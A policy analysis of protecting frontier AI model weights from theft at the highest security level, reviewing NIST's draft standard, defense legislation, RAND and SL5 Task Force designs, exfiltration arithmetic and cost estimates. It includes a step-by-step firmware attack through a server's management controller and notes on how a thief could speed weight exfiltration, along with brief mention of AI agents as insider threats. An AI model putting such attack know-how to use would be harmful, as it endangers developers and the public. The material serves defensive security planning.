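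They divide both kinds of facility into four zones. Users' requests arrive through the access zone, administrators work in the management zone, the accelerators run in the computing zone, and the storage zone holds data and models. Supercomputers are a sensible starting point because much of the hardware is similar. But scientific supercomputers are built for many researchers to log in and run their own programs, which an SL5 facility could not allow near the weights because the SL5 draft bans interactive programming there.

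The draft describes 14 areas of threat or difficulty. Some are about reliability, such as chips that make silent arithmetic errors. Several bear directly on stolen weights:

- Leftover data: if an accelerator does not clear its memory after a task, the next customer may be able to read what remains.
- Shared facilities: users, model owners and data center operators all need protection from one another, which NIST calls a three-way "trust dilemma".
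- Insiders: employees, contractors and administrators may misuse their access, and so may AI agents, which the draft also counts as insiders.
- Links between sites: attackers can intercept traffic when a company trains one model across several data centers.
- Distillation: data centers should try to detect attempts to copy a model through its answers.

Guo and Tomlinson consider firmware attacks among the most significant threats. Each server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and update the server remotely. An attack through it could work like this:

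1. The attacker gets into the management network and finds a BMC with an insecure remote interface.
2. Through the BMC, the attacker replaces the firmware that starts the server.
3. The altered firmware runs before the operating system and can bypass its protections.
4. Administrators notice the intrusion and reinstall the operating system, but the firmware is on a separate chip and survives.

The draft's main remedy is a hardware root of trust, a component that checks firmware before the server runs it. This should block firmware without a valid signature, but it would not stop an attacker who had stolen the signing key.

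The other recommendations include logging users' questions and the model's answers, requiring human approval for critical actions, and using confidential computing. NIST also recommends "zero trust", which means checking every request from every person, device and program, even inside the network. Zero trust does not prevent theft of the model if an attacker has compromised the accelerator or the firmware that controls it, because the attacker already has access to the decrypted weights. The draft therefore goes too far in claiming that zero trust prevents theft even when an attacker has compromised one component.

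The draft mentions spies, state-sponsored attackers, insiders and hostile customers, but it doesn't rank them or match them to defenses. A company could follow all of its advice and still not know whether its data center would stop a criminal gang, let alone a top-priority state operation. The advice is also general. The draft has only one sentence on limiting the rate of outgoing data, which is central to the SL5 draft, and presents it as an option for some high-security sites.

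The Action Plan called for standards for military and intelligence data centers, many of which are national security systems. NIST's standards do not apply to such systems unless the officials responsible for them approve, so the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would have to adopt the standards for them to bind those data centers.

### The wider framework and its contributors

SP 800-239 covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, building, power and cooling, supply chain and personnel to related work. NIST is developing a security framework for the whole data center, and Tomlinson presented CAISI's work on it in July 2026. The draft gives no completion date and doesn't indicate whether the framework will set different security levels for different attackers.

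Tomlinson gave the talk at a two-day online workshop that NIST and CAISI organized with the Defense Department's supercomputing program (NIST, *Securing AI Data Center*, 2026). The agenda lists the contributors (NIST, 2026).

| Contributors | Subjects |
|---|---|
| SL5 Task Force | Its draft standard; an adaptation of the government's secure-room rules for AI data centers |
| RAND | A standard for SL3; ways to establish integrity |
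| Amazon's cloud business | How security for AI differs from security for supercomputers |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Qualcomm | Attestation and confidential computing |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Securing AI services on laboratory supercomputers |
| University of Bristol | Applying a British government security framework to an AI supercomputer |

An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence represented the intelligence community and gave the opening remarks. The agenda lists no speaker from the NSA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or NVIDIA, though their staff may have attended or sent comments later. These organizations know the most about the attackers, the models and the chips. Amazon partly fills this gap because it designs accelerators and supplies them to Anthropic.

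RAND's talk on SL3, the level meant to protect against criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, suggests a more modest near-term goal than SL5. Companies could probably meet an SL3 standard much sooner, and it would give auditors something definite to check.

Voluntary guidance from NIST can become mandatory. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that federal purchasing rules already require contractors to implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls. An agency could likewise make a finished AI data center standard binding by citing it in a contract. The precedent is real, though the firm advises companies on such rules and benefits when they are seen as important.

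### What existing standards leave out

In a February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation examined where the assumptions behind older, widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO 27001, fail in a data center that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well in the settings they were written for but were not designed for AI training.

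The table compares the six gaps it found with the needs of SL5 and with NIST's later draft.

| Gap in existing standards | Need at SL5 | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses watch traffic entering and leaving, but most training traffic stays inside | Isolated enclave with limited outflow | Advises monitoring internal traffic as well |
| A break-in on the management network can spread through the cluster | Only tested and signed code | Describes the threat in detail; advises a hardware root of trust |
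| Few firms supply AI hardware, so buyers have little leverage | Evidence that nobody altered chips or firmware | Describes the threat; leaves the supply chain to related work |
| Checkpoints, the copies saved during training, need better protection | Protection for every copy of the weights | Treats checkpoints mainly as a way to recover from breakdowns |
| Monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data | Limits that work even if nobody notices a theft | Advises extensive monitoring; admits that scale makes it hard |
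| Emission controls are rare outside classified sites | Shielded rooms and racks | Leaves the building to related work |

Checkpoints are the most surprising omission. A long training run regularly saves its state so that a broken chip doesn't destroy weeks of work, and each saved state includes a portable copy of the model. Engineers want easy access to these copies, while security officers want as few of them as possible.

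Responding to an alarm is also harder in an AI training cluster than in an office network, because stopping work is expensive. If an accelerator costs $3 an hour, pausing 100,000 of them for a day to investigate would waste $7.2 million, so managers would be tempted to keep the run going.

The Foundation recommends an overlay, which is a set of additions and changes to an existing standard. A company would start with NIST's controls for high-impact systems, name weights and checkpoints as critical assets, and add rules for the accelerator network. The SL5 Task Force chose the same method. An overlay saves time because auditors and contractors already know the underlying NIST controls. But the Foundation found that accelerator networks lack some of the points where a defender would inspect traffic or enforce a rule, and an overlay can't supply that missing technology.

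### Security terms in defense contracts

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) explicitly covers model weights, along with source code, training data and the details of algorithms. The framework applies to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host such systems.

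The framework must prioritize the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems. This is a demanding standard for a commercial company, but it may not meet SL5, since the NSA networks from which Edward Snowden copied documents were also national security systems.

The law also requires the department to weigh the benefits of security against the harm of slowing AI development. This is reasonable in principle, since a rule that made American models much worse would itself harm security. But officials could easily cite this provision to weaken a requirement, and officials in the 1980s often waived their demands for high-assurance computers.

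The rules leave out some of the most valuable targets. If the department buys access to a model that a company also sells to the public, the rules might cover the company's commercial data centers, because a thief could steal the same weights there. They would not normally cover a more advanced model that the company keeps for its own research and has never sold to the government.

Two other sections of the act deal with AI security inside the department. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a policy that addresses risks such as counterfeit parts, poisoned data and unauthorized access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1533 sets up a team to assess AI models, as WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains.

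| Section | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Security policy for the department's AI | Mid-June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on practices and gaps | August 31, 2026 |
| 1513 | Status update on the contractor framework | June 16, 2026 |
| 1513 | The contractor framework itself | None |
| 1533 | Team to assess AI models | June 2026 |
| 1533 | Assessment framework, including security requirements | June 2027 |

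The contractor framework appears to be unfinished. *AI Framework for CMMC*, a guide from the consultancy Elevate Consult, described it as still under development after the June date. It is unclear whether the department met its deadlines under Section 1512.

The basis for the contractor rules has also become less certain. Congress wanted the department to build them on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program that checks how contractors protect sensitive unclassified information. Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes how the AI rules would become part of both CMMC and the defense purchasing regulations. But on July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, which was due to begin in November, and started a review to reduce the burden on companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

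That phase would have expanded mandatory outside assessments. Contractors at CMMC's middle level must still meet 110 NIST requirements, but for now they can assess themselves. The risk of a fraud claim discourages false reports, but it doesn't help an honest company find a weakness it has overlooked. The main purpose of hostile testing is to find such weaknesses before a foreign intelligence service does.

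Contract requirements also stop applying if either the company or the government ends the relationship. According to Mondaq, the national security memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A company that lost its defense work this way would no longer have to follow the department's security rules, although its weights would be just as attractive to steal.

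### What the 2027 act might add

The fiscal 2027 defense act was still a bill in mid-October 2026. An attempt to begin debate in the full Senate failed in July by a vote of 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed (US Senate, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By October, the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

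A May subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department, and would require a plan to modernize top-secret networks, including their AI computing. Its own Sections 1512 and 1513 instead cover faster deployment of AI models and policy on autonomous weapons. The subcommittee's summary mentions no change to the 2026 contractor framework.

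A separate US Senate bill, S. 4656, addresses weight theft more directly. It counts the theft of model weights, or unauthorized access to them, as a "covered incident" for companies that supply frontier models under certain government contracts. Rules about such incidents could help other companies recognize the same attack.

In June, House appropriators also added language to the defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centers on military land (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). The authorization bill the House passed in July would bar companies that lease this land from using certain foreign-made chips and circuit boards. The Army warned that the ban could endanger more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment, according to a Newsmax report reposted by BenLurkin (2026, *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans*). Banning risky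 suppliers removes some opportunities for tampering, but it does not show that the remaining chips match their designs.

### Energy Department sites and laboratories

The Energy Department can offer land, power and experience with guarded facilities. In July 2025 it selected four sites for private AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It promoted them mainly for their land and energy infrastructure. The sites are candidates for secure facilities, but their selection does not mean that developers will build data centers there that can resist attacks by a state.

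Outsiders find it harder to get close enough to a data center on a federal reservation to pick up radio signals or tamper with cables, and guards may already patrol the area. But a private developer would still choose the chips, software and staff. The government could use the lease to demand more security, for instance by requiring controls on signal emissions and tests with simulated attacks.

National laboratories also run commercial models on their own machines. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that the three nuclear weapons laboratories share. Under this arrangement, Los Alamos protects the copy of the weights on Venado, while OpenAI keeps its own copies elsewhere.

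The Energy Department's largest AI effort, the Genesis Mission, aims to speed up scientific discovery by connecting the laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models. A department official described work on a first basic version at NIST's workshop in July 2026. Connecting many users and sites suits open science but not an SL5 enclave, which needs as few connections as possible.

The Action Plan also recommends that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation fund secure testbeds where researchers can try out new AI systems. These would test uses of AI, whereas a facility for testing weight security would need engineers to build a small section of a data center, load it with dummy weights, and let professional attackers try to extract them. A national laboratory would be a natural host for such prototyping, which RAND wants done before anyone builds its proposed inference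 facility.

### Research money

The Action Plan's main security-related assignment for DARPA is a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on understanding how models work, controlling them, and making them resist misleading inputs. Better control of AI agents could reduce one insider threat, but the program's stated goals do not include preventing weight theft.

Intelligence and defense research on "AI security" often focuses on what an adversary could make a model do. IARPA's TrojAI program looked for hidden malicious behavior in trained models, and DARPA's SABER program develops attacks on battlefield AI to test it. Preventing weight theft is mostly a matter of securing chips, firmware, buildings and people, so expertise in attacking models transfers only partly.

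The research most relevant to protecting weights is therefore still the work on processors, chips and verified software that DARPA and IARPA funded for other purposes. Adapting it would require funding for specific missing parts, such as a way to enforce rules inside an accelerator network without slowing it down. The Foundation's analysis identified this gap, and neither a new standard nor a contract clause can fill it.

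## Proposals for a national effort to reach the highest level

Federal standards, contract terms and research programs each cover part of what SL5 requires, but no agency is responsible for combining the parts. Several researchers and think tanks have proposed a national effort to develop the missing technology and test it in working data centers. They want the government to pay for much of it because they expect AI companies to protect their models less well than the country needs.

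### The case for public money

A company has little financial reason to consider the harm a theft would do to others, which is an externality, when it sets its security budget. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an American model for use in a future war, which doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime. Hackers could also use a stolen model against people who never did business with its maker.

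Suppose a security upgrade costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a theft from 15 percent to 5 percent. If a theft would cost the company $4 billion and everyone else $40 billion, the upgrade saves the company $400 million on average, but saves the whole country $4.4 billion. A company that counts only its own losses will not buy it. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones.

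Competition also discourages companies from spending enough on security. The Institute for Progress (2025), an innovation policy think tank, told the government that a company risks falling behind its rivals if it spends enough to keep out China's best state hackers. Every company might prefer that all of them be secure, but none wants to slow down first. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI improved quickly, adequate security would take far more investment than companies seemed likely to make.

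Companies also cannot buy everything SL5 requires. Gekker and colleagues point out that only a government can run counterintelligence operations, give a site classified protection, or negotiate with other states about AI security.

These arguments support different policies. A rule that bound every company would end the penalty for slowing down, and would cost taxpayers little. The need for counterintelligence is a reason for agencies to share people and knowledge. The case for public money is strongest for technology that doesn't exist yet, and weaker for security that companies can already buy. A company cannot obey a rule that requires a product nobody sells. If one company paid to develop a tamper-resistant server, its rivals would also benefit, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

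### Objections to public funding

AI companies are rich, and their weights are worth billions of dollars to them. Gekker and colleagues expect companies to be able to reach SL3 and SL4 within a few years with their own money. The market for some of the technology is also growing. In a survey by an industry consortium and the market researcher IDC, reported by VentureBeat, 75 percent of organizations were adopting confidential computing, though most of them were still running trials. But vendors do not claim that these products withstand skilled physical attack, so this market will not produce SL5 on its own.

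Companies may also buy less security than they could. In 2025, Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could greatly help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete measures for comparable models. Actual security was probably better than these promises. In *Security*, a talk that May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few had begun on SL4. A year later, in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) still judged that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its best models. Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration and opposes heavy AI regulation, so concern about theft extends beyond people who want more regulation.

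Neither wealth nor government involvement has been enough to keep secrets safe. A court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and Edward Snowden leaked classified documents from the NSA.

Another objection is that public funding leads to government control. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the largest facilities, and it might later require companies to use the new security tools. A company that could run its best model only in a government building would in practice need the government's permission to use it. Nevo answers that developing the tools does not commit anyone to using them. That is true at first, but a government can mandate a tool much more easily once it exists. The government would have less power over companies if it funded tools they own than if it built the data centers.

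Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, has more practical worries. Security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and many of its technical staff are not American citizens. Dividing information as strictly as secret government programs do would slow research too much, and few leading engineers would move to a remote desert site. Thiergart prefers incentives, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a high security level.

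### Nevo's sprint

Nevo's 2025 proposal assigns work in five areas to existing agencies. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate them.

| Area | Main tasks | Agencies named |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit AI companies' code; rewrite insecure parts; make formal verification easier to use | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| Hardware | Share anti-tamper and emission-control methods; develop secure chips; map the supply chain | DARPA, National Science Foundation, CISA or CAISI, Commerce Department |
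| Personnel | Screen staff; control access to weights; help staff report threats | CISA, CAISI, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Facilities | Study, test and build secure data centers | CAISI, Defense, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security departments |
| Security operations | Attack AI companies' systems as a test; collect and share intelligence on threats | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

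The facilities would come in three steps:

1. The agencies study whether they could convert existing sites, what a new one would need, and what legal powers they have.
2. The Defense or Energy Department pays for small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not do the main training. These test SL5 components, train staff and serve government customers.
3. One of those departments leads the construction of full-scale facilities with AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

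Starting with pilots is sensible because mistakes are cheaper to fix in a small building. Nevo would also use the pilots for emergency storage of models found to be dangerous after training. This would protect a model only once it was moved there, since a spy might already have copied it during training.

For hardware, Nevo wants research to reach at least level 5 on the government's nine-level technology readiness scale. At that level, a component works under realistic test conditions but is not yet a product. Britain's Morello board reached at least that level, but Arm still did not put CHERI into its commercial designs. An effort that stopped at level 5 would probably also need a committed buyer.

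The security exercises would take place every three months. Government hackers would exploit undisclosed software flaws, physically break in and deceive staff, and would sometimes start with an employee's credentials. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. The government might struggle to staff all this, since the NSA declined to help lead the Pentagon's chip assurance effort for lack of people and space. Nevo partly allows for such problems by choosing tasks that would each be useful on their own.

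### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025. A year later its technical group had 100 members, including security engineers from leading AI companies and government specialists. It aims to let a company switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI companies to build the system themselves, with government help where private measures fall short.

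The draft starts with the measures that take longest to put in place, such as buildings, chips and vetting programs, because a company cannot add these at short notice. Later versions will build on the rules for Defense Department cloud systems that hold secret data.

Because the draft is an overlay, an auditor who knows NIST's controls can see what is new. For example, NIST tells organizations to prevent information from leaving without permission but does not specify how. The draft adds the hardware limit on outgoing data.

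Each weight enclave must be in a single building, but the wider SL5 network around it can link several sites over encrypted lines. An engineer could therefore work from an office in San Francisco, if it met the same strict rules for secure rooms. This would avoid the move to the desert that worried Thiergart.

The draft also plans for AI systems that do research. A model inside the enclave could design an experiment, and a confined computer elsewhere on the SL5 network would run the code. This lets the company try new code quickly while keeping it away from the weights.

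New data from outside first goes to a separate staging area, where software scans it for content designed to manipulate a model and people check anything the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker's material.

A bigger limitation is that the network has no outside connections, so it cannot serve the public. If a company sold access to the same model from an ordinary data center, a thief could steal the weights there. The draft therefore makes the most sense for a model that a company keeps for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such models to become more valuable for research than for sale.

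### How long a theft would take

The draft gives no figure for the limit on outgoing data, so this example uses several. A model with 2 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has 2 terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits.

Time to copy the weights = size in bits ÷ bits per second leaving the enclave

At 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second, copying the model takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. But the same link must also carry the model's answers. If the model writes 20 words a second for each user and each word takes 6 bytes, each answer in progress uses 960 bits per second.

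| Limit on outgoing data | Answers it can carry at once | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 megabits per second | About 100 | 5 years |
| 1 megabit per second | About 1,000 | 185 days |
| 1,000 megabits per second | About 1 million | 4.4 hours |

A limit like this could protect a research site or a government office, but not a mass-market service that sends all its answers through one outlet.

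The table assumes the thief uses the whole link. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid detection would need ten times as long, and might end up with an obsolete model. But the thief could halve the time by storing each parameter in half a byte, often with little loss of quality. If ten enclaves held the same model and each had its own 1-megabit link, the thief could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in less than 19 days. The bandwidth limit therefore has to cover all the enclaves together.

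Companies can lower the limit by sending out less model output. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or sending only a broad plan for an experiment and having a weaker outside model fill in the details.

Bandwidth limits do little to protect small secrets. Ten kilobytes of code describing a better training method would pass through the 1-megabit link in less than a tenth of a second. The limits also do not prevent distillation.

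### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's August 2026 design excludes training to protect a finished model more strictly. It divides the facility into separate parts connected by data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A common kind has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and only a light sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back. Formally verified protocols control what passes between the parts.

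A facility built this way might handle a question as follows:

1. The question enters through an inward diode and reaches a part that has no access to the weights.
2. That part checks the question's length and format and passes it on by a verified protocol.
3. The model, in its own part of the facility, writes an answer.
4. The answer leaves through a separate outward diode.

A hacker normally sends a command, looks at the result and adjusts the next command. In this design, the hacker could do that only through questions and answers in the permitted format. The design would still need to limit how much the answers could reveal about the weights.

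A March 2026 presentation helps explain the thinking behind such a facility. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe planning an AI data center that could resist a state. Comer works at RAND, and the choices closely match RAND's design, although the presentation does not call it an SIDC. Comer and Young began with the losses they wanted to prevent, not with a list of known attacks. They then wrote down each step in the data center's work, removed every step and feature it could do without, and set rules for what remained. They repeated this several times and settled on five choices:

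- Service can be slow and intermittent.
- The software is fixed and has no network connection.
- The equipment is custom-made for one purpose.
- Few physical materials may enter.
- As few people as possible work on site.

Comer and Young see little promise in adding controls to a general-purpose system, which is roughly what the SL5 draft does. They are probably right about systems that only run a finished model, because an attacker cannot exploit a feature that isn't there. But a research site needs many of the features they removed. Neither approach has yet faced a realistic attack on a working facility.

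The restrictions also limit who would want an SIDC. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. If its service were as intermittent as Comer and Young's, it would suit overnight intelligence analysis much better than emergency response. Fixed software could also make it slow to adopt new models, because a model with a new internal design might need different software, which engineers would have to check again.

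An SIDC could serve as one of Nevo's pilots. RAND's report already covers some of what the feasibility study would examine, but it was not a government study. RAND started the work itself and paid for it with its own income and philanthropic gifts.

### A secure device for the weights

Gekker and colleagues describe how engineers could build similar protections into a single device, the secure weight module. The weights would sit in memory that the maker can write only once. Questions and answers would use separate memory, and the fixed connections to it could not carry weights. The chip would perform only the operations needed to run a model, and an independent monitor would raise an alarm if it did anything else.

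One proposal is to develop the device's chip, its tamper protection and a safer way to deliver answers as separate projects, then combine them. To deliver answers more safely, the device might reveal only the few most likely next words, because the probability of every possible word could tell an attacker more about the weights. Decades of cryptographic research have shown how hardware security modules can use keys safely, but no comparable theory exists for AI models. The device also could not run any future model that needed operations its chip lacked.

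### How experts ranked the options

The same report ranks public-private partnerships sixth in importance among 68 possible AI security projects. They did not make its list of the ten most cost-effective priorities. Gekker and colleagues calculated cost-effectiveness with this formula:

Cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (number of existing projects + 1))

Partnerships scored 0.17 for cost-effectiveness, while the last item on the cost-effective list scored 0.48. The top item, an online collection of security resources, scored 2.29. Experts rated it much less important than partnerships (8.75 against 38.5), but it would take far less work. The ranking is therefore a good guide for a small organization choosing a project, but less useful for deciding whether a government should try to reach SL5.

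The importance ranking is also fragile. Although the study drew on more than 20 experts, only 14 attended the workshop that rated importance, and they did not all rate every project. They gave scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a five counted ten times as much as a four. The published average and spread for partnerships fit just six ratings: two fives, three fours and a three. Changing one of the fours to a five would have moved partnerships to first place, while changing one of the fives to a four would have dropped them out of the top ten.

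Gekker and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of those three own part of it. Irregular's researchers helped design the study, and the disclosure lists partnerships as one of the recommendations that could bring the company more business. Specifications for elite hacking tests, which ranked second in cost-effectiveness, could also bring it business. RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

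The main proposals also come from a small group of people. Nevo led RAND's 2024 report, wrote the sprint proposal and is a senior author of the ranking study. The SL5 draft thanks three of that study's other authors. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

### Compute zones, prizes and weapons laboratories

The Institute for Progress proposes "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for very large AI data centers if companies accepted strict security rules. A secure company would then get electricity sooner than its rivals, so security would no longer make it fall behind. This incentive would work only if companies could not get power as quickly elsewhere. The institute would start from existing security standards but concedes that they are not enough against the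 most sophisticated attackers.

One proposal would have the Defense Department build a pilot AI cluster at SL4, one level below Nevo's goal. It also suggests a prize, perhaps run by DARPA, for tamper-resistant enclosures that do not slow AI chips much. A prize suits this problem because judges can attack each entry and pay only for one that withstands the attacks.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, wants NIST to write standards equivalent to SL4 and SL5. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) also calls for AI security research centers at the Energy Department's laboratories, and for classified sites for simulated attacks. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the institute proposes that the Commerce Department map the data center supply chain and discourage the use of Chinese parts.

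Gekker and colleagues consider the Energy Department's laboratories a natural place to start secure AI development because they already guard nuclear secrets. Adapting them would still be a large job. Lawrence Livermore's nuclear weapons supercomputer, El Capitan, uses about 30 megawatts of power, while a Special Compute Zone would host clusters of at least 5,000 megawatts. A weapons laboratory could therefore house a pilot much more easily than a full training site.

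The laboratories' way of working would cause the problems Thiergart described with clearances, foreign staff and compartmentalized information. Their safeguards have also failed badly, as when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with clearance, gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb while working at Los Alamos. An AI facility at a weapons laboratory would still need measures that work against trusted employees, such as a hard limit on outgoing data.

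## What the effort would cost and how long it would take

The proposals for reaching SL5 describe what to build in far more detail than what it would cost. Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars appears to be the only published estimate for full-scale facilities. Published dates are more common, but they range from today to the 2030s.

### The published estimates

Some of the available figures come from documents with related aims. In March 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments in response to the OSTP's Request for Information* gave the new SL5 Task Force's first target for activation, the time from a company's decision to adopt SL5 to a working system. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI into a testing center with its own high-security computers. The Institute for Progress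 proposes an AI Security Office to look for sabotaged models.

| Date | Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | RAND | "Currently not possible"; some measures may take years | SL5 in general |
| March 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | One to three months | Activation of SL5, once the preparation is done |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Within three years | Having the option to deploy SL5 |
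| 2025 | Nevo | Two to three years | Coordination of the security work across government |
| 2025 | Nevo | Tens of billions of dollars | Construction of full-scale SL5 facilities, after the pilots |
| Undated | Institute for Security and Technology | Three to six months | Activation |
| Undated | Federation of American Scientists | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year | An expanded CAISI with secure computers |
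| Undated | Institute for Progress | $250 million, then billions over several years | A pilot on sabotaged models, then wider AI security |
| March 2026 | Thiergart and colleagues | 2028 or 2029, plus six months for activation | Readiness for SL5 at sites that train and run models |
| 2026 | Gekker and colleagues | About one year for SL3, two to three for SL4, at least five for SL5 | AI companies, with government help for SL5 |
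| 2026 | Gekker and colleagues | 18 months to four years | Development of tamper resistance against states |
| 2026 | Gekker and colleagues | Several years | A secure weight module ready for production |
| August 2026 | RAND | "Can be built today" | A secure inference data center |

The Task Force's promised activation time has grown from one to three months in 2025 to six months in 2026, probably because a year of work with company engineers revealed more tasks that nobody can finish in advance. The longer wait matters because a company may decide to adopt SL5 only after a model turns out to be dangerous or unusually valuable. A thief would then have six months to steal the model from a less secure system. Six months is also enough only if the buildings, chips and vetting programs already exist, and those take years to put in place.

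### Why the dates conflict

Five years from mid-2026 is mid-2031. The Task Force wants SL5 available two or three years before that, and RAND considers one kind of SL5 facility buildable now, so these dates cannot all be right for the same project.

RAND's date is the easiest to reconcile with the others because its facility only runs finished models on fixed software. "Can be built today" also refers to when work can start, not when a facility would open, and RAND still wants detailed design and prototyping first.

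Leaving out training is only part of the explanation. The secure weight module would also run only finished models, yet Gekker and colleagues think it is several years from production. The difference is probably that RAND's facility limits physical attacks by restricting who can get near the machines, while the module has to protect the weights from someone who already has the device.

The Task Force's timeline is harder to reconcile with that of Gekker's group. The Task Force's date is for readiness, so a company that decided to adopt SL5 at the end of 2029 would have it in mid-2030. That is still a year earlier than Gekker's group estimates, and a company that was ready at the start of 2028 would be three years ahead of that estimate.

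The starting date could explain some of the gap. The Task Force began work in March 2025, and five years from then is March 2030, close to the late end of its own schedule. But this explanation works only if companies and chipmakers also started the slow tasks in 2025, and the March 2026 draft was still urging them to start.

A better explanation is that one date is a goal and the other is a forecast. The Task Force wants SL5 in place before AI companies automate their own research, and Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. In 2025, Thiergart promised the option of SL5 within three years, but said the work needed to happen in one or two and judged that the field was about three years late. In March 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology had suggested that companies might want to deploy SL5 within one to two years, a period that ends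 in March 2027, before any of the Task Force's readiness dates.

The five-year figure is therefore safer for planning a site that trains models, although Gekker and colleagues present it as an estimate, without a detailed schedule. Nevo's figure of two to three years does not contradict it, because that period covers coordination between agencies, not the completion of full-scale facilities. Nevo also co-wrote the five-year estimate.

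### A rough budget

Past programs make it possible to check whether "tens of billions" is plausible. The low and high cases below rest on these assumptions:

1. Research takes six programs the size of DARPA's SSITH, which had about $71 million. They cover accelerator isolation, tamper resistance, emissions, chip inspection, verified software and limits on outgoing data. The high case doubles the price to allow for inflation and harder targets.
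2. One secure chip reaches manufacture. The low case uses the £37.5 million of public money that went into Morello, or about $49 million at $1.30 to the pound. Morello adapted an existing processor, so the high case allows $500 million for a new design.
3. A pilot facility costs as much as the Federation's proposed center and runs for three years. The low case has one pilot at the Federation's lowest prices. The high case has two at its highest prices, with the setup cost doubled to pay for SL5 protection.
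4. Full construction means ten data centers at $2 billion each, including the chips. The price comes from TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, which mentions a data center of that value. Security adds 25 percent in the low case and 100 percent in the high case.

| Part | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Research programs | $0.43 billion | $0.85 billion |
| One secure chip | $0.05 billion | $0.5 billion |
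| Pilot facilities | $0.36 billion | $2.03 billion |
| Full construction | $25 billion | $40 billion |
| Total | About $26 billion | About $43 billion |

The total is consistent with Nevo's figure only because it includes ten data centers, which would be expensive even without extra security. If AI companies would have built them anyway, SL5 adds $6 billion to $23 billion to the cost.

The security premium is the weakest assumption, since there seems to be no published figure for it. Each additional 10 percentage points adds $2 billion, more than the low estimate for research and pilots. A pilot's design and construction records would replace this guess with real prices, which is a good reason to build one before committing to full-scale sites.

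The pilot estimate is also uncertain because the Federation's center is only a proposal. It can be partly checked against a real contract, in which the Defense Department agreed to pay IBM up to $576 million for a trusted enclave inside a chip plant. That amount is between the low and high cost estimates for a single pilot.

The number of programs is also a judgment call. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests that DARPA add two program managers, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain. Fewer programs would cost less but leave other gaps to companies or to agencies such as the NSA.

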